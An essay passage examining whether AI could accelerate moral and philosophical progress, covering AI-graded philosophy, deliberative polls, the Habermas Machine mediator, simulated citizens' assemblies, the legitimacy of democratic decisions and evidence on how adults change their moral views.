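In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one editor reported rejecting AI-written papers but giving substantial feedback on them, because they often contained an interesting idea. Typical faults were formal machinery that the paper never used and arguments that it promised but never gave. About half of these papers seemed to argue that AI can't be a knower, and the editor will probably stop giving feedback on those.

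Authors who use AI are verifiers too, since they have to approve what it writes. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that approving a text is no substitute for composing it. Even experts don't know everything that shapes their choice of words, so they may not notice when a sentence they accept differs in meaning from the one they would have written. This matters more in philosophy than in most subjects, because whether an argument succeeds can depend on whether it says "may" or "must".

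A contest now under way is a better test of AI philosophy. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, launched it to gauge what AI can do, according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. The announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, invites essays on any philosophical topic that are mainly the work of AI, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) praises the judges but notes that they lean toward technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect language models to do better. Even if the winning essay is brilliant, finding it will have taken the work of a dozen or more busy philosophers.

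### A ladder of evaluators

If human judgment is the bottleneck, AI could gradually take over the judging. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that human philosophers first grade AI systems on how well they reason, and that developers use the grades to improve them. Once the systems were better than most philosophers, they would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. Graders would assess a system's skill, whether or not they agreed with its conclusions.

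The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. This is plausible, since many people who could never have written Derek Parfit's books can see that they are very good. The plan would also get around the shortage of human time, because philosophers would do only the first round of grading. The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in Cooper and colleagues' test suggests that the first step is feasible.

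The later steps are riskier because small errors can add up. Suppose each generation's standard for good philosophy has a correlation of 0.9 with the standard of the generation before, and the differences are random. After ten generations, the correlation with the original human standard is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Some of that change might be improvement, since the whole point is to end up with better judges than ourselves. But the philosophers at the bottom couldn't tell how much was improvement and how much was drift. The DeepMind model, which graded itself, came to prefer a more forceful style after just two rounds. (A real ladder would start from expert grades and use much stronger models, so it might do better.)

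One way to strengthen each step is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers. Cooper and colleagues point out that an AI might make an argument so complicated that the judge can't find the flaw, and that this problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere.

Even if we could grade skill in moral reasoning perfectly, that might not lead to one answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. For *MOREBENCH*, experts wrote excellent reasoning for opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is no real difference. A fair test of reasoning should give such similar scores, but they don't help anyone decide what to do in those dilemmas.

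Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several ladders separately and trusting the points they agree on. This is sensible unless the ladders start from the same human texts and learn the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be no better evidence than agreement between copies of one model.

### Choosing a method on questions with answers

Carl Shulman's plan is to train many superintelligent AI systems to form beliefs in different ways. For example, the systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases versus general principles, or to simplicity versus fitting every observation. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most accurate systems about ethics. This avoids the need to grade philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog also describes the plan and considers it arguably the most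 promising.

We already do something like this with people. If a friend is usually right about politics and money, you might listen to her more carefully about a moral problem too. The plan would also make good use of computing power, because computers can check millions of answers in mathematics, and outcomes eventually show whether forecasts were right.

How well it would work depends on whether methods that are more accurate on checkable questions are also more accurate about ethics. This is the weak-verifier problem again, with r as the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy. If r were 0.2, near the top of the range in *MOREBENCH*, the best of a thousand methods would be only 0.65 standard deviations better than average at ethics. A perfect judge could beat that by picking from just three. Cooper and colleagues' results are more favourable, since the models that do best on other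 tests also judge philosophical arguments best. Their test seems more relevant, because it measures whether models can spot bad arguments rather than how many considerations they mention. But neither test compares ways of forming beliefs or measures whether a model reaches the right moral conclusion.

Some moral differences between AI systems would never show up in tests with checkable answers. Two systems could reason in exactly the same way, except that only one starts with the intuition that killing is worse than letting die. They would prove the same theorems and make the same election forecasts, so we couldn't use such tests to decide which to trust on the trolley problem. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning might not be enough without the right starting intuitions, but hopes that superintelligent systems would at least lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale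 of a problem. That would help with the many moral mistakes these biases cause.

Overall, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%, and thinks it likely that they would at least get closer than people do. (Whether there are right answers to find is a separate question.)

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

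Wei Dai is much less hopeful. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Dai lists five ways this could happen in a world with powerful AI:

- People solve the important problems first and build the answers into the AI.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into the AI.
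- The AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or from simulations of them.
- Humanity stops technological progress for thousands or millions of years while it thinks.
- AI systems obey their users and protect them, and enough users care about philosophy to get the answers eventually.

Dai thinks each of these will be hard to achieve, especially while companies and countries are competing. The ladder belongs mostly under the third. Shulman's plan is meant to get the benefits of the second without the understanding.

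A commenter asked why people couldn't build an obedient AI first and then use it to work out what good philosophical reasoning is. Dai replied that defining good philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is bad at philosophy probably won't help much. People would also have to rely on the AI's arguments before they could reliably tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones, and some of those arguments might change their values for the worse. Dai added that companies may neglect philosophical ability because customers pay more for technical ability.

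The commenter thought the gap between technology and philosophy might even shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and AI may have more room to improve there. The commenter called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Another commenter suggested that we might need only good enough answers for a pretty good future. Dai agreed that we might be lucky but didn't want to depend on it.

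Dai is too pessimistic about ordinary mistakes in his reply to the first commenter. You don't need a theory of philosophical reasoning to see what is wrong with the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, at least once somebody has pointed it out. An AI system that reliably pointed out such mistakes would improve many moral arguments, and people could check its objections one at a time. It is harder to judge two arguments for opposite conclusions when both have survived every objection anyone can find. Neither the ladder nor Shulman's plan has a convincing way to choose between them. A town that has to decide about its hospital can't wait for such a method, so its residents will have to discuss the arguments and then vote.

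## Deliberating in groups and making decisions that bind

Suppose 100 residents meet to discuss whether the town should close its hospital, and each speaks for five minutes. The meeting lasts 500 minutes, or more than eight hours, and each person spends nearly all of it listening. If they split into ten groups of ten, they finish in 50 minutes, but each person hears only nine of the other 99. They could reshuffle the groups until everyone had heard everyone, but that would take at least eleven rounds, or 550 minutes, longer than the original meeting.

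Many people can talk at once in different rooms, but each listener can follow only one speaker at a time. If a million people each listened to all the others for five minutes apiece, it would take them about nine and a half years without sleep. Organisers of public deliberation usually avoid this by inviting a small random sample and hoping that it reaches roughly the conclusions everybody else would.

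### Assemblies and deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin invented one such method, the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them briefing materials that people from opposing sides have vetted. They then bring the sample together, usually for a long weekend. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with a trained moderator and put questions to rival experts. At the end they answer the original survey again in private. The organisers don't ask for a group decision, so participants feel less pressure to agree.

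In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent four days in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, for a poll called America in One Room. Republicans and Democrats had been sharply divided on 26 of the proposals in the first survey. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Republican support for protecting people whose parents had brought them into the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats moved too, but often further in the direction they already leaned, and their opposition to admitting fewer refugees rose from 58% to 75%. Views hardly changed in a control group of 844 people who answered the surveys but didn't meet.

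Those are very large changes for one weekend, but they may not have lasted. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants eventually went back to their old views, though they remained more engaged in civic life.

A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and makes recommendations. In 2016 the Irish government asked an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens what to do about the constitution's Eighth Amendment, which prohibited abortion. They met for five weekends and questioned legal and medical experts. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that 79 of the 91 members who voted (87%) opposed keeping the amendment in full. In a later vote, 64% supported access to abortion on request, according to The University Times' *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion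 Access* (2017). In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the amendment.

These figures are weak evidence that deliberation changes minds, though people often cite Ireland as proof that it does. A month before the assembly voted, an opinion poll found that only 16% of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was, close to the 13% in the assembly. The assembly may have done more to show politicians that ordinary people could discuss abortion calmly.

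The Irish process took about 19 months from the first meeting to the referendum, including about six for the assembly. If a computer had produced the assembly's report instantly, the whole process would have been only about 1.5 times as fast. A parliamentary committee still had to consider the report, and the country still had to campaign and vote. The Council of Europe describes the pace as deliberately slow, to leave time for debate among the public and within the parties.

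### What changes people's minds

Knowing which part of deliberation changes people's minds would help us speed it up. A computer can deliver good information to everyone in the country at once, and a million people can think about it at the same time. But if people change their minds mainly by talking, deliberation has the same limit as the hospital meeting, where people have to take turns speaking.

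The strongest evidence for deliberation comes from Tanzania, which had discovered natural gas worth about fifteen times its annual economic output. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,000 adults about how to use the money. One group watched a documentary about gas. Another watched it and then spent two days discussing the options and questioning experts. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only the one that deliberated detectably changed its opinions. Its support for paying the money directly to households, for example, fell sharply. The discussion groups didn't drift toward the views of their initial majority, male members or facilitator, which critics of deliberation had feared.

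In another experiment, the effect of discussion depended on the issue. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a weekend in New Haven, Connecticut, where 133 people discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. Half of the groups started with the airport and half with taxes, and everyone answered a survey before switching topics. On taxes, those who had just discussed the subject moved about 0.31 points away from local control, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the others hardly moved. On the airport, the difference between the two halves was small enough to be due to chance. The local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and only seven about revenue sharing, so people had probably already heard most of the airport arguments.

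Private thought seems to matter as well. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied an Australian citizens' jury whose members changed their attitudes more while taking in information than while formally discussing it, but the study had no control group. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) made a fairer comparison among 402 Americans considering immigration. Some discussed it online in small groups for up to an hour. Others had to watch the same videos and weigh the same trade-offs alone. The rest had access to all the material but could skip it. Compared with this last group, thinking alone raised scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points over 41 survey questions, and discussion raised them by 5.8.

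So thinking alone brought more than half the benefit of a discussion, and people can do it without finding a time when everyone is free. But many of the questions were about whether participants liked the session or felt it had changed their minds. On a factual quiz, people who thought alone gained 7 points and those who talked gained 4, a difference that could easily be chance.

An AI system can help with the part of deliberation that people do alone. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,173 Americans discussed a policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. About 62% of the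 chatbot groups had better discussions than the median video group. The written exercise made no detectable difference to the discussions. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

The same AI model ran the chats and scored the discussions, which is a weakness, though the researchers checked some of its scores against those given by another model and by people. The survey answers don't depend on its scores. Opinions moved by about the same amount over the whole session in all three conditions (0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale), but with the chatbot, more of that movement came before the discussion started. An assembly with little meeting time might use this by having members do some of the work at home.

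AI could easily supply thousands of new arguments, but they might help less than expected. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups. When people voiced support for a proposal, their group tended to move toward it afterwards. The link was stronger when they justified their support well, but no stronger when their arguments were new. This is only a correlation, but it suggests using AI to help participants explain their reasons before using it to find new ones.

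### AI as a mediator

A public consultation in the United States about who should get donated kidneys first led to a rule that doctors and patients widely praised, but it took 20 years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give this example to explain why faster methods would be worth having. They work mainly at Google DeepMind, where several of them had built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The team published its experiments in 2024. The machine works like this:

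1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winning drafts and ranks them for real.
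5. Members criticise the statement they ranked highest, and the machine repeats the process to revise it.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 helps to find compromises. Suppose there are five people and three drafts. The second model predicts that two people would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one person ranks B first, but three of the five prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B wins under the kind of rule the machine uses. When the researchers removed parts of the system to test their contributions, this election mattered most.

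*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine gave minority views about their proportional weight at first, and more after the round of criticism. These results come from the team that built the machine, so an independent replication would be welcome.

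Unlike most tasks in ethics, this one can be checked quickly, because participants can say within minutes whether they endorse a statement. More computing power should therefore help, because the machine can write more drafts and its developers can use people's real rankings to improve its predictions. However, people may endorse a statement because it is vague. Nearly everybody in town could accept "The hospital should stay open if we can afford it", but that wouldn't settle whether to close it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites a critic, Volpe, who doubts that a system built to maximise agreement suits deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas himself never thought that deliberation should aim at consensus.

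The machine also speeds up deliberation only modestly. A full round on one question takes about 15 minutes, nearly all of which people spend reading and writing. If a human mediator spent five minutes on each of the two statements, the round would take about 25 minutes, so the machine would make the process about 1.7 times faster. A machine a thousand times faster would save almost no additional time. *Habermolt* (2026) likewise notes that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

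One statement can't adequately represent thousands of opinions. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent about 20 people. A typical requirement is that if any 20 people could all approve of some statement, at least one of them must approve of a statement on the list. This includes statements that nobody has written yet, so a language model has to search for ones that many people would accept. In a trial, the method reduced the written opinions of 100 people to five statements.

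A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), found that such lists are often fragmented. The program starts with a high standard of approval, which a long statement that most like-minded people support may narrowly miss. A short statement aimed at a few of them meets the standard and goes on the list. By the time the program lowers its standard, those few already have a statement, so the long one may no longer have enough supporters. The program also had very little information about each person, which made short statements look better than they were.

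AI could also do some of the organisers' work. America in One Room needed about 40 moderators. A deliberative poll of a million people would need about 77,000, and AI moderators are much easier to add than human ones. Machine translation could let people who share no language talk to each other. The million participants would still each have to give up a weekend, and the use of AI might put some of them off. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it.

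A more modest use is to represent people who aren't in the room. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. The tool transcribed the conversation and generated comments from the point of view of absent groups. Participants said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, but some of its comments were too general, and some people worried about relying on it. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents argue about a policy from the standpoints of the people it affects. If they fail to agree, the system reports the disagreement and the reasons for it instead of forcing a compromise.

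### Counting the votes

After people deliberate, they may have to vote, and a vote can fail to produce a clear winner even when everyone knows what they want. Suppose a third of residents rank the options for the hospital as keep, shrink, close. Another third rank them shrink, close, keep, and the rest rank them close, keep, shrink. Two thirds then prefer keeping the hospital to shrinking it, two thirds prefer shrinking it to closing it, and two thirds prefer closing it to keeping it. The majority's preferences form a cycle, like those in the case of Prude and Lewd.

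Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, deals with circles in majority preferences by choosing the ranking that disagrees least with the voters, counting one disagreement each time a voter puts two options in the opposite order. Finding that ranking is NP-hard. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 77 years to check them all.

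For most real votes, computing power stopped being an obstacle long ago. The town could work out its three-way choice by hand. When there are more options, a better method is to build up the best ranking from the best rankings of smaller sets of options. With 20 options there are about a million such sets, which an ordinary computer can handle in seconds. Each further option doubles the work, but public votes seldom have dozens of options, and more voters add only to the counting.

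Talking beforehand may also make circles less likely. Circles can't occur if the options fit on a line, such as from the most to the least public spending, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one such line. On revenue sharing, that share rose from 52% to 80% over the weekend, mostly in whichever half of the groups had just discussed the subject. More participants agreed on what the main issue was, though they still disagreed about the best policy.

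### Simulating the assembly

AI agents could deliberate much faster than people, holding thousands of simulated assemblies in an afternoon. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes the idea of "proxy citizens", language models that stand in for particular people or groups in civic processes, and *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an assembly would reach the same result as a real one. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers took the records of 498 people from the first survey, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. They told a language model each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and had the agents debate in groups of six. They repeated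 this with six models. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |
| After three rounds of speaking alone | not tested | 27.9% to 48.6% |

All six simulated panels ended up with a majority against the reactors, while the real panel supported them. It would have been more accurate to assume that nobody would change their mind, since 57.0% is closer to 59.2% than any of the simulations came. (That shortcut would have failed badly in Dallas.)

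The last row is perhaps more worrying, because agents that never saw one another's arguments ended up with nearly the same results as agents that debated. This suggests that agents didn't change their answers mainly because they listened to each other. In another test, the researchers gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied who had supposedly made it. In every model, agents were less likely to switch sides if the argument came from a fellow participant than if it had no source. When the researchers presented the argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of agents switched.

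A reader could not have detected this from the transcripts. In related debates on other Korean policies, the agents gave reasons, were respectful and responded to one another more as the discussion went on. But agents that had spoken only to themselves scored at least as well for justification and respect.

The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which included three days of meetings with experts and moderators. The researchers also gave the models no thinking time and only five facts about each person. A more detailed simulation with better models might do much better, and more compute would help with both. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with many real assemblies whose results the models hadn't seen, but there aren't many assemblies. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments that people can then consider. That seems sensible,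 because an argument can be useful even if no real resident would have thought of it.

### Would a perfect prediction be enough?

If a future program could predict exactly what a real assembly would conclude, there would be a good case for not holding the assembly. A deliberative poll already depends on a kind of prediction, since Farrar and colleagues describe its results as a glimpse of what the whole public would think if it deliberated. The 526 people in Dallas stood in for well over a hundred million voters who weren't there. If we take the sample seriously because it resembles everybody else, we should also take seriously a program that resembles them more closely. We could also easily consult it about thousands of questions that nobody would give up five weekends to discuss.

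Some democratic theorists would object that this misses what deliberation is for. Minozzi and colleagues describe two views. On Robert Goodin's view, talk is useful because it gets people to weigh reasons in their own heads, which is what matters. On Michael Neblo's view, the conversation itself is part of what makes the decision better. Neblo's view clearly rules out replacing the assembly with a prediction, but Goodin's doesn't support it either. Goodin could accept people thinking at home instead of talking, but a program can predict their conclusions without them weighing any reasons.

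A different objection, made by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. If you had offered me $100 for a painting on Monday, I might have accepted, not knowing that it was valuable. That doesn't entitle you to take it for $100 on Wednesday. Even if I would still accept, you would have to ask me. Similarly, doctors may act on what an unconscious patient would have wanted, but they have to ask a patient who is awake, however sure they are of the answer.

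Consent can't fully explain why democratic decisions have authority, because they also bind people who don't consent. A third of Irish voters wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment, and the new law applies to them too. A more plausible explanation is that they had an equal say in the decision. Replacing their votes with a prediction would take that say away, even if the prediction were accurate. A resident who changes her mind on the way to the polling station can still vote differently, and observers can recount the ballots if somebody doubts the result. If a program has already counted her predicted vote, she has to persuade whoever runs it that the prediction is wrong.

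The philosopher David Estlund argues that being right doesn't make someone the boss. Your neighbour may know better than you how to raise your children, but that doesn't entitle her to raise them. By the same argument, a program shouldn't have the last word just because it reliably made better decisions. This seems persuasive for closing a hospital or changing a constitution. It is much less persuasive for bus timetables, where officials already guess what residents want, and few people would feel wronged if a computer guessed better.

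In the Irish process, the assembly only gave advice, and voters made the decision in a referendum. A good simulated assembly could probably do some of the advising if people came to trust it, and it might take an afternoon instead of six months. The referendum would still need a campaign and a vote, and so would the town's decision about its hospital.

The argument from consent fails for people who can't take part. Nobody can ask the city's future residents how much their lives should count in today's decisions. Simulated residents of the next century could at least raise objections that nobody today has a reason to raise. But the real residents' values may differ from ours in ways that no training data contain. According to *Artificial Utopia* (2025), it is an unsolved problem whether language models can represent even the change in values that a single citizens' assembly might cause.

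## Learning from living under a moral view

Suppose a town votes to close its hospital after a thorough and friendly deliberation. Five years later, some who voted to close it wish they hadn't. They now know what it's like to live without a hospital, though nobody has given them a new argument.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill called for "different experiments of living". He thought that because people are fallible, they should be free to argue for different opinions and to try different ways of life, so that they could find out in practice what each way of life is worth. They had to try them at their own risk and without injuring anyone else.

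One person can't try out a new law of property the way they can try vegetarianism. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who follows the pragmatist John Dewey, applies the idea of trying out a moral view to rules that a whole society lives under. She says in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) that the principles of right and wrong are those that everybody could accept together. What people can accept is partly an empirical question, and philosophers, who are few and unrepresentative, can't answer it by reflection alone. People often regret real decisions that they considered carefully. Anderson concludes that we should trust our reactions to imaginary cases even less, because we take those cases less seriously.

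Her alternative is to start from the rules we have, try living by different ones, and see whether the consequences satisfy everyone who lives under them. Powerful people tend to assume that the rules suit everybody, so the method also needs ways to correct that bias.

### Abolition as an experiment

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) points out that belief in a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the 19th century. People had trouble reaching this view by argument alone. The French philosopher Condorcet, for example, opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women. He wanted women to have their rights immediately, but his plan for emancipation would have kept most of those born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades, to protect the economy and the owners' fortunes. Anderson sees this difference as a sign of bias.

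Slaves in the American South kept escaping to the North when they had the chance, and few if any free workers went south to ask for enslavement. These choices are very good evidence against the claim, which slaveholders argued at length in print, that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North.

It wouldn't have persuaded a slaveholder who admitted that slaves hated slavery but thought their wishes didn't matter. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests judging a moral change by the process that produced it, so that we don't simply assume our own views are right. If people changed their minds after reducing their biases or trying a different way of life, we have some reason to call the change progress. This helps, but it doesn't remove all moral assumptions. Many slaveholders refused to accept abolition, just as slaves refused to accept slavery, and somebody has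 to decide how much each refusal counts. No experiment established that the slaves' refusal counted for far more, though that seems obvious now.

People can also disagree about what an experiment showed. Britain's Colonial Secretary called emancipation in the British Empire a "mighty experiment". *Introduction* (Gabriel, 2023), the opening of a history of the debate about it, describes what followed. The law freed some 800,000 people in 1834, but most had to keep working under the planters' control until 1838. Americans argued about the results for more than thirty years. Abolitionists looked at whether the freedpeople worked productively and whether their education, morals and religion had improved. The freedpeople had their own aims, such as fair contracts and control over their family lives, and some went on strike or left the plantations. If sugar production fell as a result, you could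 call emancipation a failure or conclude that people with a choice didn't want to work on sugar plantations.

Better production figures wouldn't settle that disagreement. The freedpeople's participation in it mattered more. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, their participation produced greater freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have.

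### When the experiment changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, describes a different problem with choosing an experience that will change you. Suppose you are deciding whether to have a first child, and your decision depends on what being a parent would be like for you. Paul argues that you can't know this until you are one. Becoming a parent is also likely to change what you care about, so you don't know what you will want afterwards. An experience is transformative if it changes both what you know and what you want in this way. You can't follow the usual advice to work out how good each option would be and choose the best, because you can't work out how good becoming a parent would be.

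The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out the main replies. Some philosophers think we can know more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman, for example, suggests that helping to raise a much younger sibling shows you something of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that if it shows you enough, you have already had the transformative experience.

Other philosophers rely on testimony. If everybody enjoys looking into a box, although nobody can describe what they see, you can surely make a reasonable decision to look. Paul accepts that you could choose on such grounds, but then you aren't choosing based on what the experience would be like for you, and Paul thinks an authentic choice about your own life has to come from your own perspective. That standard seems demanding. If a thousand people much like you tried something and nearly all were glad, it would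 be strange to ignore them for the sake of authenticity.

Knowing who is much like you is harder. Sarah Moss describes a survey in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural (an injection for pain relief) do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural can't assume that her own chance is 50%. More data can reveal differences like this if somebody recorded the relevant facts.

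Richard Pettigrew would use statistics about how people's preferences change, and then give weight to the preferences of your past, present and future selves. Here is a simplified version with made-up scores. You now give a childless life 10 and life as a parent 4, but as a parent you would give it 12. If you stay childless, your preferences stay the same. If the later self has weight w, the life with a child scores

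4(1 − w) + 12w = 4 + 8w

This exceeds 10 only if w is above 0.75. Surveys of parents could help estimate the 12, but they can't settle how much weight to give a self you haven't yet become. Paul objects that the method treats your future selves like other people. It is also unclear whether a 12 from one self means the same as a 12 from another.

Paul's own solution is to ask the higher-order question of whether you want to discover what this life is like and who you would become. You can answer that without knowing whether you would enjoy the life. This solution works better for one person than for a government, which would need a very good reason to transform millions of people just to learn what they would become.

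Experiments in living are hard to interpret. People who have lived under a rule for years may approve of it only because it has changed them, and you can't tell from their approval alone whether they have learned something or merely got used to it.

### More trials and longer trials

Suppose a village decides that its members should share all their income equally. The founders are enthusiasts, so a better test is whether their children, who never chose the arrangement, want to stay when they grow up. That takes about twenty years. If a thousand villages try it at once, we will learn much more precisely how many children stay and which versions of the rule work best, but it will still take about twenty years.

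When an effect builds up gradually, a larger trial can partly replace a longer one. If sharing income raises trust by 10 points over twenty years at an even pace, the effect after four years is only 2 points. The number of villages needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so an effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many villages. A four-year trial in 2,500 villages could therefore detect the effect about as reliably as a twenty-year trial in 100. But the short trial can't show whether trust will keep rising, level off or collapse when the founders retire. And if an effect appears only in the second generation, a four-year trial will miss it, however many villages it includes.

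More computing power would speed up this kind of learning very little. If designing and analysing a trial takes one year and living through it takes twenty, instant design and analysis would only shorten the total from 21 years to 20. Villages can test many versions of a rule at the same time, but a version that fixes a problem discovered in year twenty can't start until then.

### Whether adults change their minds

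Experiments in living work faster if the people taking part can change their moral views. If adults rarely change theirs, a society has to wait for new generations.

Researchers have to interview the same people at least three times to distinguish a lasting change of mind from a passing one. Suppose a hundred people switch their answer between the first and second interviews. If they have changed their minds for good, nearly all of them will give the new answer again in the third. If they are just wavering, about half will switch back.

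Vaisey and Kiley (2021) applied a more elaborate version of this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. Three groups of Americans answered the questions between 2006 and 2014, each over about four years, which made 536 sets of answers. Of these sets, 71% fitted settled views better, 16% fitted lasting change better, and the rest were unclear. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars showed lasting change in all three groups.

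The same two sociologists had earlier used these data to analyze 2,259 people's answers on whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of these people, 257 switched their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third. If 37 people had changed their minds for good and half of the other 220 repeated the new answer by chance, the total would be 147. So perhaps 1.6% of the sample really changed their minds.

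Four years may be too short, which is also the problem with short trials. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues describe a study by Lersch that used surveys lasting up to 36 years. It found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. That would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Edelmann and colleagues' own analysis of 609 questions in five countries also found that change was common but usually small. In the United States, college graduates changed less than other people.

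Same-sex marriage is the main exception. All six questions about gay rights in the American data showed lasting change, so many adults must have revised their views. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Gay rights were unusually prominent in public debate at the time, which probably made people more willing to reconsider. If so, this would be hard to repeat for every moral question, because the public can pay attention to only a few issues at once.

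If adults never change their minds, opinion moves slowly even when the young disagree sharply with the old. Suppose adults live for sixty years after turning 18, and 80% of each new generation supports something that 30% of the old generation supports. After twenty years, a third of adults are new, so support has risen by a third of 50 points, or about 17 points.

It is also less clear that this kind of change is learning. Younger people may have seen what was wrong with the old view, or they may simply have grown up hearing a different one.

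### Possible shortcuts

If the slow part is waiting for people to live, studying lives already lived could save time. Historical records describe many experiments in living under a moral view, some lasting centuries, and computers can search these records much faster than people can. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, analysed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999, which would take about 208 years to read at one a week. Of the variation that time could explain, 54.7% was better explained by the author's year of birth than by the date of publication. A similar study of sermons, letters and court records might show when moral attitudes changed, and whether individuals changed their minds or new generations replaced older ones.

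Records of an old trial could replace a new one if the two were similar enough and people wrote down what mattered, but often they didn't. Gabriel had trouble recovering the freedpeople's views because officials and planters produced most of the documents. One remedy is to infer people's hopes from what they did, and a computer could search every surviving newspaper for strikes and departures. But it can't find testimony that nobody recorded, and some of history's most important experiments happened only once. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the historian Christopher Brown argues that no enduring, successful moral campaign against slavery existed anywhere before the British one of the 1700s. We can't learn how often other societies would have developed such a campaign, however many documents we read about the British one.

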